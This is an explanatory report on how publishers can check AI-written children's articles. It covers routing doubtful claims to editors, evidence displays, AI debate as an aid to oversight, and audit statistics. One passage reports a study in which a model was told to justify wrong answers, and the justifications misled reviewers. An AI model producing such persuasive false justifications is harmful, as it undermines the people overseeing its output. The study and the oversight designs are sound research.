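An editor who has never heard of Tambora or Krakatoa can still catch the false claim that Tambora's eruption was smaller than Krakatoa's if the source gives the volumes of both eruptions. She can also check whether dates, numbers and units match the source, and whether the article contradicts itself, for example by giving one mountain two different heights.

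A good source also helps editors find some harder errors. The teachers in *EduPanel* could probably have caught the false statement about when a cell copies its DNA by checking the relevant page of a biology textbook.

An editor who doesn't know the subject can miss other problems even with the source open. If the source says that magma rises because it is less dense than the rock around it, and the article says that it rises because it is hot, she can see the difference but can't tell whether the shorter version will mislead a twelve-year-old. She also can't always tell whether a source's date matters. A page from 1995 on why volcanoes erupt may still be sound, while a page from 2021 on when Mauna Loa last erupted is out of date. She won't notice that the article leaves out pyroclastic flows if she doesn't know they exist.

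These judgements need an expert, but the editor can avoid some of them. If the source says "most volcanoes" and the article says "volcanoes", she doesn't have to decide whether the difference matters, because she can put "most" back. An expert can also help in advance by listing what every article on a subject must mention. A list for volcanoes might take an hour to write, and any editor could then use it for every volcano article. None of the experiments below tested such a list, but it seems an easy way to catch omissions.

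### Sending people the claims that software is unsure about

Comparing 150 claims with their sources takes time, so a publisher may want the editor to see only the doubtful ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of an AI checker and of people recruited online, who could search the web but had only a short tutorial on fact-checking.

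The checker agreed with the labels on 87.7% of the sentences. A single recruit agreed on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several recruits on 80.6% (84.7% in an appendix to the paper). But the recruits did better than the checker on sentences where it had low confidence, so these overall figures alone are not enough reason for a publisher to drop human review.

To measure the checker's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. They discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 per sentence, and defined confidence as the share of these that agreed with the majority verdict. For example, confidence is 91% if 30 of 33 runs reach the same verdict and 61% if only 20 do.

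Repeated runs probably work as a measure of confidence because a checker with weak or conflicting evidence tends to reach different verdicts. They don't reveal consistent errors, since a checker that gives the same wrong verdict in every run has a measured confidence of 100%.

Recruits then judged the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or less, about 15% of the total. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, and the recruits' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the recruits' verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later round, recruits also saw the evidence the checker had found, but not its verdict, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

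The checker alone gave about 236 wrong verdicts, and the best combination gave about 167. Roughly 125 of those 167 were on sentences the checker was confident about, so no recruit saw them. Even perfect recruits couldn't have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%.

The result may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. Their checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old. Untrained people would probably do better than a newer checker on fewer sentences.

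These percentages don't show what share of the false sentences the checker caught. If 12.3% of the sentences were false, software that approved every sentence would also score 87.7% while catching no errors. Jain and colleagues don't report how many sentences were false. Suppose it was 10%, or about 192. The checker's 236 wrong verdicts could then include all 192 false sentences or none of them, so it could have caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of the errors. A publisher that copies this method should count missed errors and false alarms separately.

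### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested what to put on the screen by giving the uncertain sentences to ten separate groups of recruits. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table compares three groups.

| What recruits saw | Correct when the checker was right | Correct when the checker was wrong | Correct overall |
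|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the checker's accuracy.)

The checker's reasoning and verdicts helped a lot when they were right and did serious harm when they were wrong. Since the checker was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the two effects largely cancelled out. Quotations alone helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because good evidence is useful even to someone who disagrees with the checker's reading of it.

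A verdict gives people a reason to skip the evidence. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people deferred to software more when checking its explanation took a lot of effort. Wrong verdicts misled recruits even though the screen told them that the checker could be wrong. This still happened in a version where recruits could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

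The quotations helped less as recruits gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, recruits without help got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Practised recruits had presumably learned to find good evidence themselves, so they gained little from the quotations, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Some of the weaker recruits may also have dropped out.

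Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could join that round. Routing reached 90.3% when practised recruits worked without help.

A publisher's editor checks claims every week, so she will soon have more practice than any of these recruits. Ready-made evidence may not make her much more accurate, but it could still save her time. At DeepMind, every kind of help slowed the recruits down, perhaps because they read it and searched the web as well. An editor whose article already comes with sources doesn't have to search the web for each claim.

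### The full source, a few passages or an explanation?

At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check a model's answers against a known source. The model had extracted the answers from three articles about threatened animals, covering points such as where a study took place, what threatened the animal and what the main finding was. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible but incorrect ones. One wrong answer placed a study of a Scottish bird in Canada.

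One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer, and the last group saw a model's explanation of the answer.

| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

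The last two columns are estimates from the overall figures in the paper. Call the catch rate c. Participants are right when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, and the right answers they accept also count towards the share of answers they accept. Subtracting one share from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

Accuracy − acceptance = 0.3c − 0.3(1 − c)

With the full article, participants judged 85.7% of the answers correctly and accepted 71.5%, which gives c ≈ 0.74.

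Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and these differences could be due to chance. But these figures don't show how the groups differed. People who saw explanations accepted almost every answer, which is correct for the 70% that are right but not for the rest. They were as sure of their judgements as the other groups were, so an editor couldn't tell from her own confidence that she was accepting wrong answers.

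The researchers deliberately biased the explanations. They told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes produced explanations against the wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept them. A model instructed to check the answers would probably have misled fewer people, so 40% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Still, the DeepMind checker was meant to give correct verdicts, and its reasoning also misled people when those verdicts were wrong.

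Participants who saw passages worked faster than those who saw the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more right answers. The three paragraphs they saw may sometimes have lacked the evidence, and they couldn't open the rest of the article. In an article with 150 claims, an editor who rejected 16% of the true ones would raise about 24 false alarms, so she needs a link to the full source.

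Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short answers such as a place name, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations and perhaps slightly better than those with passages. So an editor can check a date against one paragraph, but she should read the whole page to check a sentence that summarizes it. She will probably catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did, because errors in her articles are much rarer.

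### Deciding before seeing the software's view

An editor who records her own decision before seeing the software's verdict can't simply copy it. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this order, or a forced pause, reduced over-reliance. The successful procedure in *DeepFact* used the same order.

The drawback is that people may cling to their first answer, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. A publisher can counter this by requiring an editor who disagrees with the software to point to a sentence in the source that settles the matter. Wiki Education similarly asks its contributors for quotations.

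Routing can also reveal the software's ratings before the editor makes her own judgment. If she sees only low-confidence claims, she knows that the software rated the others higher. She may then read the rest of the article less carefully, just as radiologists were less careful where their software had marked nothing. She should therefore read the whole article before she learns which claims the software flagged.

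### Can a debate help a non-expert?

Another approach is to have two models argue opposite sides, in the hope that each will expose the weak points in the other's case. A person who doesn't know the subject then decides which is right. AI safety researchers proposed this to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, and an editor checking a specialist article is in a similar position.

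The strongest recent support comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The initial share was below half partly because the researchers had made sure about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve.

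Even after the debate, participants were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Combining several people's votes worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. A publisher that wants a second opinion should ask two editors to decide separately instead of holding a meeting.

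In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. The claims were different, so this doesn't mean the debates were better.

The DeepMind experiment is evidence against using debate for this kind of work. One group saw two full outputs from the checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These recruits were right on 64.9% of the uncertain sentences, slightly less often than the group with no help and clearly less often than the group with quotations. This was a weak version of debate, since nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and the recruits had to read at least twice as much text as any other group. But an editor with twenty minutes would have the same difficulty with long arguments.

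Much of the disagreement depends on whether the judge can see the evidence. Carro and colleagues' participants had only the arguments. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, but helps little when the judge can read it too, as an editor with the source open can. Debate might be more useful for deciding whether a simplification misleads, because checking a single passage can't answer that question, but none of these experiments tested debate on such questions.

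An editor may not need a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first objection, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

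These judges were models, and Carro and colleagues found that people and models respond differently to debate. One model's judgments became more accurate after debate, while another's seemed to get worse. Still, one short objection with a quotation takes very little of an editor's time, and she can check the quotation.

### One article, from first reading to approval

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but most of its steps come from the experiments above. In the earlier volcano example, the article has 150 claims, each linked to a source passage. Before the editor opens the article, software checks every claim many times and stores its verdicts where she can't see them.

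1. The editor sees the article exactly as a child would, with no marks or scores. She reads all of it and notes contradictions, strange numbers, explanations she can't follow and anything a child might try at home. She also compares the article with the expert's list of what it must mention.

2. She then sees selected claims one at a time, each beside its source passage, with the source's date and a link to the full page. They include the claims she marked, those with low software confidence, and every claim that gives safety advice, makes a comparison or explains a cause. For each one, she answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to the question "Does the source say this?"

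3. After she has saved her answers, the software shows its objections. Each consists of one or two sentences and a quotation, and the software raises one only where it disagrees with her or doubts a claim she hasn't checked. She can accept the objection or answer it with a quotation of her own.

4. She corrects what the sources settle, sends the remaining questions to an expert, and rereads every paragraph that she or the software has changed. The publisher then freezes the text.

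The editor would see the false sentence about Tambora in step 2, because it is a comparison. The passage gives the two volumes, so she would answer "no" and rewrite the sentence. If she accepted it by mistake, the software could flag it in step 3. The error would reach a child only if both missed it.

At the speed of the CSIRO participants who saw passages, the editor would take about 82 minutes to check all 150 claims, which would cost around £28 at £20 an hour. If software picked out 15% of the claims and the rules on safety, comparisons and causes added another 20 claims, she would check about 42 in 23 minutes. The whole review would take just under 40 minutes, including ten for the first reading and five for the objections. These figures are optimistic because the CSIRO participants were checking short answers about articles written for the general public. She would also depend on the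 software for the other 108 claims, apart from what she noticed in her first reading.

The editor can send the expert specific questions, with the sentence and source attached, instead of asking for a review of the whole article each time. For example, the editor might ask, "According to the source, magma rises because it is less dense. May we say that it rises because it is hot?" A geologist could answer five of these in a few minutes. The table lists when to ask a question and what the editor can do if nobody is available to answer it.

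| What triggers an expert | Example | What to do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that could injure a child if it is wrong or incomplete | "You can walk away from lava." | Hold the article |
| An explanation that differs from the source's | "Magma rises because it is hot." | Go back to the source's explanation |
| Good sources that disagree, or one that may be outdated | Two death tolls for Krakatoa | Give both figures with their sources, or neither |
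| An objection that no quotation settles | The software doubts what caused a cold summer | Delete the claim if the article works without it |
| A new subject with no expert's list | The publisher's first article on earthquakes | Hold the article until an expert has written one |

An editor who deletes a doubtful claim can remove the only warning about a danger, just as an automatic filter can. After every deletion, she should reread the section and ask what a child would now believe.

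A publisher without an expert can reasonably ask two more non-expert editors and take a vote on what a source says. On the DeepMind sentences that the checker was unsure about, single recruits who saw the evidence were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. A vote is much less useful for checking whether something essential is missing, because three people who have never heard of pyroclastic flows will all approve the article without them.

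A second model should not take the expert's place, because it may make the same mistake as the first. If the question concerns safety and no expert answers it, the article stays unpublished, even if every sentence matches its source.

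## How can a publisher test whether a pipeline may run without review?

A publisher could stop reviewing a group of articles if an audit showed that serious errors in that group were rare enough. In an audit, specialists check a random sample of claims that have already passed every automated check. At £20 an hour, checking 6,000 claims for four minutes each takes 400 hours and costs £8,000, while even a forty-minute review costs about £13 per article, or £130,000 for a catalogue of 10,000. But a badly designed audit provides very little evidence that review is unnecessary.

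The publisher first has to define a serious error in writing. By the ranking of mistakes above, dangerous advice, false accusations and wrong explanations would count, but a wrong date would not. Without this distinction, no pipeline could pass a strict test, because if one claim in a hundred is false, a sample of 3,000 claims contains about 30 false ones.

### How many clean claims are enough?

Suppose the auditors check n claims and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

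95% upper limit for p ≈ 3/n

If a check of 300 claims finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below one in 100. With 3,000 claims and no serious errors, it is probably below one in 1,000. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it to plan a study of a painkiller. If none of the study's 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

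A clean result also depends on how hard people looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out. If auditors catch only half of the errors, they will find, on average, one per 1,000 claims when the true rate is two. The upper limit then doubles to 6/n, so the publisher needs 6,000 clean claims instead of 3,000 for the same limit.

A pipeline's error rate has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. A pipeline that averages one serious error per 3,000 claims has a third of the allowed error rate, but a sample of 3,000 claims will have no serious errors only 37% of the time. If the publisher decides in advance to allow one error, testing against the same limit takes about 4,750 claims, and this pipeline's chance of passing rises to 53%.

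The publisher can't repeat a failed audit until the pipeline passes. A pipeline with exactly one serious error per 1,000 claims has a 5% chance of passing a single audit and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Japan had a similar problem with school textbooks, which state examiners check before schools may use them. In *教科書検定制度の改善について（報告）* (2020), the council that advises on these examinations complained that some publishers submitted books far below the required standard and in effect used the examiners as proofreaders. It proposed a maximum of two resubmissions for a rejected book. A publisher whose pipeline fails should likewise repair it before drawing a new sample.

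### Why claims from the same article count for less

Checking 20 complete articles is the easiest way to collect 3,000 claims, but errors cluster within articles, so auditors learn less from the 150th claim in an article than from the first.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests for language models. One test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the fact that questions about the same passage are related made the standard error (a measure of how uncertain an average is) about three times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the standard error changed by only 10%, so a publisher has to measure the effect on its own articles.

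Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on the cultural values of language models, attributes to Kish:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of claims checked per article. ρ is 0 if errors in the same article are unrelated and 1 if an article's claims are always all correct or all wrong. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives a rough number of independent claims. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.05.

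| How the auditors pick 3,000 claims | Design effect | Independent claims | Upper limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 claims in 20 articles | 8.45 | About 355 | 0.85% |
| 10 claims from each of 300 articles | 1.45 | About 2,070 | 0.14% |
| 1 claim from each of 3,000 articles | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Twenty articles are also too few to measure ρ well. *GYROval* mentions about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of statistical analysis, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard error bars can fail when samples are small.

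Auditors who check only one claim per article will never notice an omission, so they should also read some complete articles against the expert's list of what each must mention. If they find no dangerous omissions in 300 articles, the rule of three puts the rate below one article in 100, provided they would have noticed every one. At ten minutes per article, reading them takes 50 hours.

### Separate samples for each subject

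Suppose 3% of the claims in a catalogue are about experiments that children can do at home. A random sample of 3,000 claims will include about 90 of them. Even if all 90 are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is 3.3%, or one claim in 30. The catalogue as a whole would pass the audit with hardly any evidence that its most dangerous pages are accurate.

Each group therefore needs its own sample. Drug safety specialists do the same with patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups such as age groups. A publisher should divide articles by difficulty as well as subject. An audit that skipped two tasks in the Munich statistics exam would have missed more than a third of the faulty comments.

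Dividing the catalogue quickly becomes expensive. Ten subjects with three levels of difficulty make 30 groups, and checking 3,000 claims from each would take 6,000 hours and cost £120,000, almost as much as giving every article the short review. The publisher could instead require 3,000 clean claims only where an error could injure someone, and 300 for each of the other groups. If three groups carried that risk, the test would take 1,140 hours, or twice as many if the auditors catch half of the errors.

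Some groups of claims are too small to test. If the catalogue has only 2,000 claims about home experiments, the publisher can't draw a sample of 3,000 and might as well have someone review them all.

### Planted errors

The sample sizes above depend on the auditors' catch rate, which varies widely from person to person. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* examined 30 reviewers who judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event, such as harm from treatment. Their catch rates, estimated with a statistical model, ranged from 5.6% to 93.1% and averaged 65%. If the weakest of these reviewers had checked 3,000 claims and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be one in 56 claims instead of one in 1,000.

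A publisher can measure the catch rate by turning, for example, 60 true claims into false ones and mixing them into the audit sample. The auditors know the sample contains planted errors but not where they are. If they catch 30 of the 60, their catch rate is about 50%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. A cautious publisher would use 37% and require 8,100 clean claims. If the auditors catch half of 200 planted errors, the range narrows to 43% to 57%, and 7,000 claims are enough. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none reaches the published text.

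The best errors to plant are mistakes that editors found in earlier drafts, including wrong explanations and missing warnings. Random changes to names and numbers would make the auditors seem better at catching errors than they are. Planting too many errors would do the same, because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors remain. QEDcat's *The Freddo Frog path to perfection* explains the idea with fish. Someone tags 900 fish, releases them into a lake, and later catches 1,500 fish, of which 300 have tags. That is a third of the tagged fish, so the catch probably contains about a third of all the fish in the lake, which makes the total about 4,500. Planted errors serve as the tagged fish. If auditors catch half of them and also find 12 real errors, the sample probably contained about 24 real errors, of which about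 12 remain.

### Estimating what two auditors both missed

Two auditors who check the same text separately can produce a similar estimate without planted errors, by the method Polya described for misprints. In the earlier example, with 20 and 15 finds and 10 in common, the second reader found half of the errors that the first one found. Her 15 are therefore probably about half of all the errors:

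Estimated errors = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Subtracting the 25 different errors they found leaves the 5 they missed. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate vital events such as births and deaths.

The estimate is too low when both auditors miss the same hard errors. Suppose a text has 20 easy errors, which each auditor catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each auditor finds about 20 errors, and about 16 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 24 errors, which is about as many as the auditors have already found between them. The publisher would conclude that almost no errors were left, although about 16 remain, nearly all of them hard.

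Estimating each type of error separately helps, because a large overlap between the auditors' findings on wrong dates could otherwise hide a small overlap on wrong explanations. The auditors should also have different backgrounds and not see the same software flags. Even then, the estimates leave out any error that neither auditor could recognise, and only planting an error of that kind would show that they miss it.

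The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. It would be about 38 with 8 shared errors instead of 10, and 25 with 12. If the auditors find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. Both may be catching very few errors, or one may be checking dates and the other explanations. In either case, the publisher shouldn't treat the text as safe.

### When is a review worth its cost?

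Factories also have to decide whether to inspect their products, and Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a rule for this that Deming proposed in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If inspection costs $1 and a defective piece costs $100, the result is 1%. It is then cheaper to inspect every piece if more than 1% are defective, and to inspect none if fewer are. The rule assumes a stable process, so the factory still has to measure the share of defects regularly to notice when it changes.

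The earlier formula for adding a reviewer applies the same idea to articles. If the harm per error is the total over all readers, review is worth its cost when:

Cost of review < errors present × catch rate × harm per error

Suppose an article contains 0.9 errors on average, the reviewer catches half, and a review costs $60. The review removes 0.45 errors on average, so it is worthwhile if each error does more than about $133 of harm. With 200 readers, that threshold is about $0.67 per reader. If only one reader in twenty remembers the error, the threshold is about $13 for each child who ends up with a false belief.

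With 200,000 readers, the threshold falls to less than a tenth of a cent per reader, or about 1.3 cents per child who remembers the error, and almost any false claim does more harm than that.

A second reviewer is harder to justify. If she also catches half of the remaining errors, she removes 0.225 errors, at $267 each. She will probably catch fewer, because the first reviewer has already caught the easy ones. The proofreading model that Tierney criticises in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* also weighs the cost of each extra reading against undetected errors, but it assumes that every error is equally easy to find.

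This rule should use the publisher's best estimate of the number of errors, not the upper limit from an audit. If an audit finds no serious errors in 3,000 claims, the upper limit is still 0.15 serious errors per article of 150 claims, though the real number may be a tenth of that. A publisher that used the limit might assign reviewers to this group instead of another with more errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in this way when used to make decisions.

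### Should anyone put a price on harm to children?

A strong objection to the whole calculation is that the publisher saves the money while the child bears the harm. The publisher also chooses the figure for harm, so it can usually get the answer it wants. And following the rule may lead the publisher to skip review of a page that gives dangerous advice because few children will read it.

The alternative is a fixed ceiling on the error rate. The publisher decides, for example, that no group of articles may appear unreviewed unless an audit has shown fewer than one serious error per 1,000 claims, whatever review would cost. Money still affects the choice of ceiling. A stricter limit of one in 10,000 would require auditing 30,000 claims and finding no serious errors, and a publisher that decides against it does so partly because of the cost. But the publisher makes that decision once, in public,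 before it knows which articles will be expensive to review.

It seems best to use the ceiling to decide which groups of articles may go unreviewed, and the break-even rule to pick out articles in those groups that are still worth reviewing, mainly the popular ones.

China already sets maximum error rates for publications. The General Administration for Press and Publication's *Regulations on the Administration of Book Quality* (2004) require a publisher to recall a book within 30 days if it has more than one error per 10,000 characters. Anyone directly responsible for three such books in a year loses their professional qualification and may not edit books for three years. *报纸期刊质量管理规定* (2020), the corresponding rules for the press, allow periodicals two errors per 10,000 characters and newspapers three.

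These limits cover misprints as well as false claims, and oddly, a long misprint can count for more than a factual error. *期刊编校差错率计算方法* (2026), a method for counting errors in periodicals, counts a factual error as one error, or two if it concerns an important name or date. It counts a misprint or gap of more than five characters as four. A children's publisher should weight errors by the harm they can do rather than by their length.

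Japan's limit for textbooks looks generous. Under *（改正案）教科用図書検定審査要項* (2020), a draft revision of the examiners' rules, a book fails if examiners object to 100 or more passages per 100 pages. A single extremely serious defect that runs through a whole chapter can also be enough. Examiners object to more than false statements. The education ministry's *検定審査不合格となるべき理由書* (2025) lists inconsistent terms and sentences pupils would struggle to understand among its reasons for rejecting a technology textbook. Jiji Press's *中学教科書ページ7.6%増 「対話的学び」重視* (2020) reports that 4 of 110 books failed in the 2020 round.

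Even when a Japanese textbook is below the limit, its publisher has to correct the passages before it goes into schools. The limit only identifies drafts good enough to be worth correcting. A limit for unreviewed articles has to be much stricter, since nobody corrects them before children read them.

### Re-testing after a change

An audit applies only to the pipeline that produced the sample. If the publisher changes the model, the prompt (the instructions it gives the model) or the sources, claims found clean in earlier audits no longer count. A newer model can be worse, as Claude Opus 4.6 was at citing sources. Four changes a year, each followed by a 400-hour audit of one group, would occupy one auditor for almost the whole year. The publisher can reduce the auditing time by keeping the same version of the model for as long as possible and making several changes at once.

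A publisher can use a smaller test to reject bad changes before a full audit. It runs the old and new versions of the pipeline on the same topics and compares the results topic by topic. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for language models because two models usually do poorly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes some of the random variation. In one of his examples, this reduced the variance by a third.

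Small tests often miss real increases in errors, though. A publisher needs about 2,300 independent claims from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the claim error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does such calculations and can allow for claims that aren't independent.

### Watching for errors after release

Sources go out of date and new topics come in even if nobody changes the pipeline, so auditors should keep checking a few claims every week. The publisher also needs to decide in advance how many errors are too many. Medical trials offer a model. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, includes a table of how many serious complications should make the investigators consider stopping, such as two among the first 27 patients or three among the first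 44. They would accept a rate of up to 4%.

The same method with a limit of one serious error per 1,000 claims gives this table:

| Serious errors found | Consider stopping if auditors have checked no more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 530 claims |
| 2 | 1,100 claims |
| 3 | 1,740 claims |
| 4 | 2,430 claims |

At each of these points, the probability that the true rate is above the limit is about 90%. If auditors catch only half of the errors, the numbers of claims double. The method initially treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is too pessimistic for a pipeline that has just passed an audit, so some alarms will be false. For safety advice, a few days of unnecessary review are acceptable.

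Reader reports can reveal errors that the weekly sample misses. The publisher should log each report with the article, the claim, its source and the version of the pipeline. It shouldn't use the number of reports to estimate an error rate, because readers don't report errors they don't notice. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how often side effects occur.

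When an editor confirms an error, she should find out where it came from before correcting the article. If a geological survey's page gave the wrong height for a mountain, every article that used that page needs checking, and the stored links between claims and sources make those articles easy to find. If the prompt caused the error, the publisher has to fix it, regenerate the affected articles and treat the result as a new version. The publisher should remove incorrect safety advice at once, while the editor looks for the cause.

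Japanese textbook publishers must correct factual errors they find in approved books and notify the schools using them. They made between 15,590 and 38,211 corrections a year from 2017 to 2019, though these include updated statistics and layout changes. The council proposed that publishers also list corrections on their websites and make the ones schools most need easy to find. A publisher of online articles could do the same for teachers, who may have printed the old version.

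If a group of articles exceeds its limit, the publisher should withdraw the whole group, because the unsampled articles probably have the same fault. Articles can return one at a time after human review, or together after the pipeline passes a new audit. A Chinese book publisher has 30 days to recall printed copies, but a website can remove a page within minutes if someone is monitoring the numbers and has the authority to remove it.
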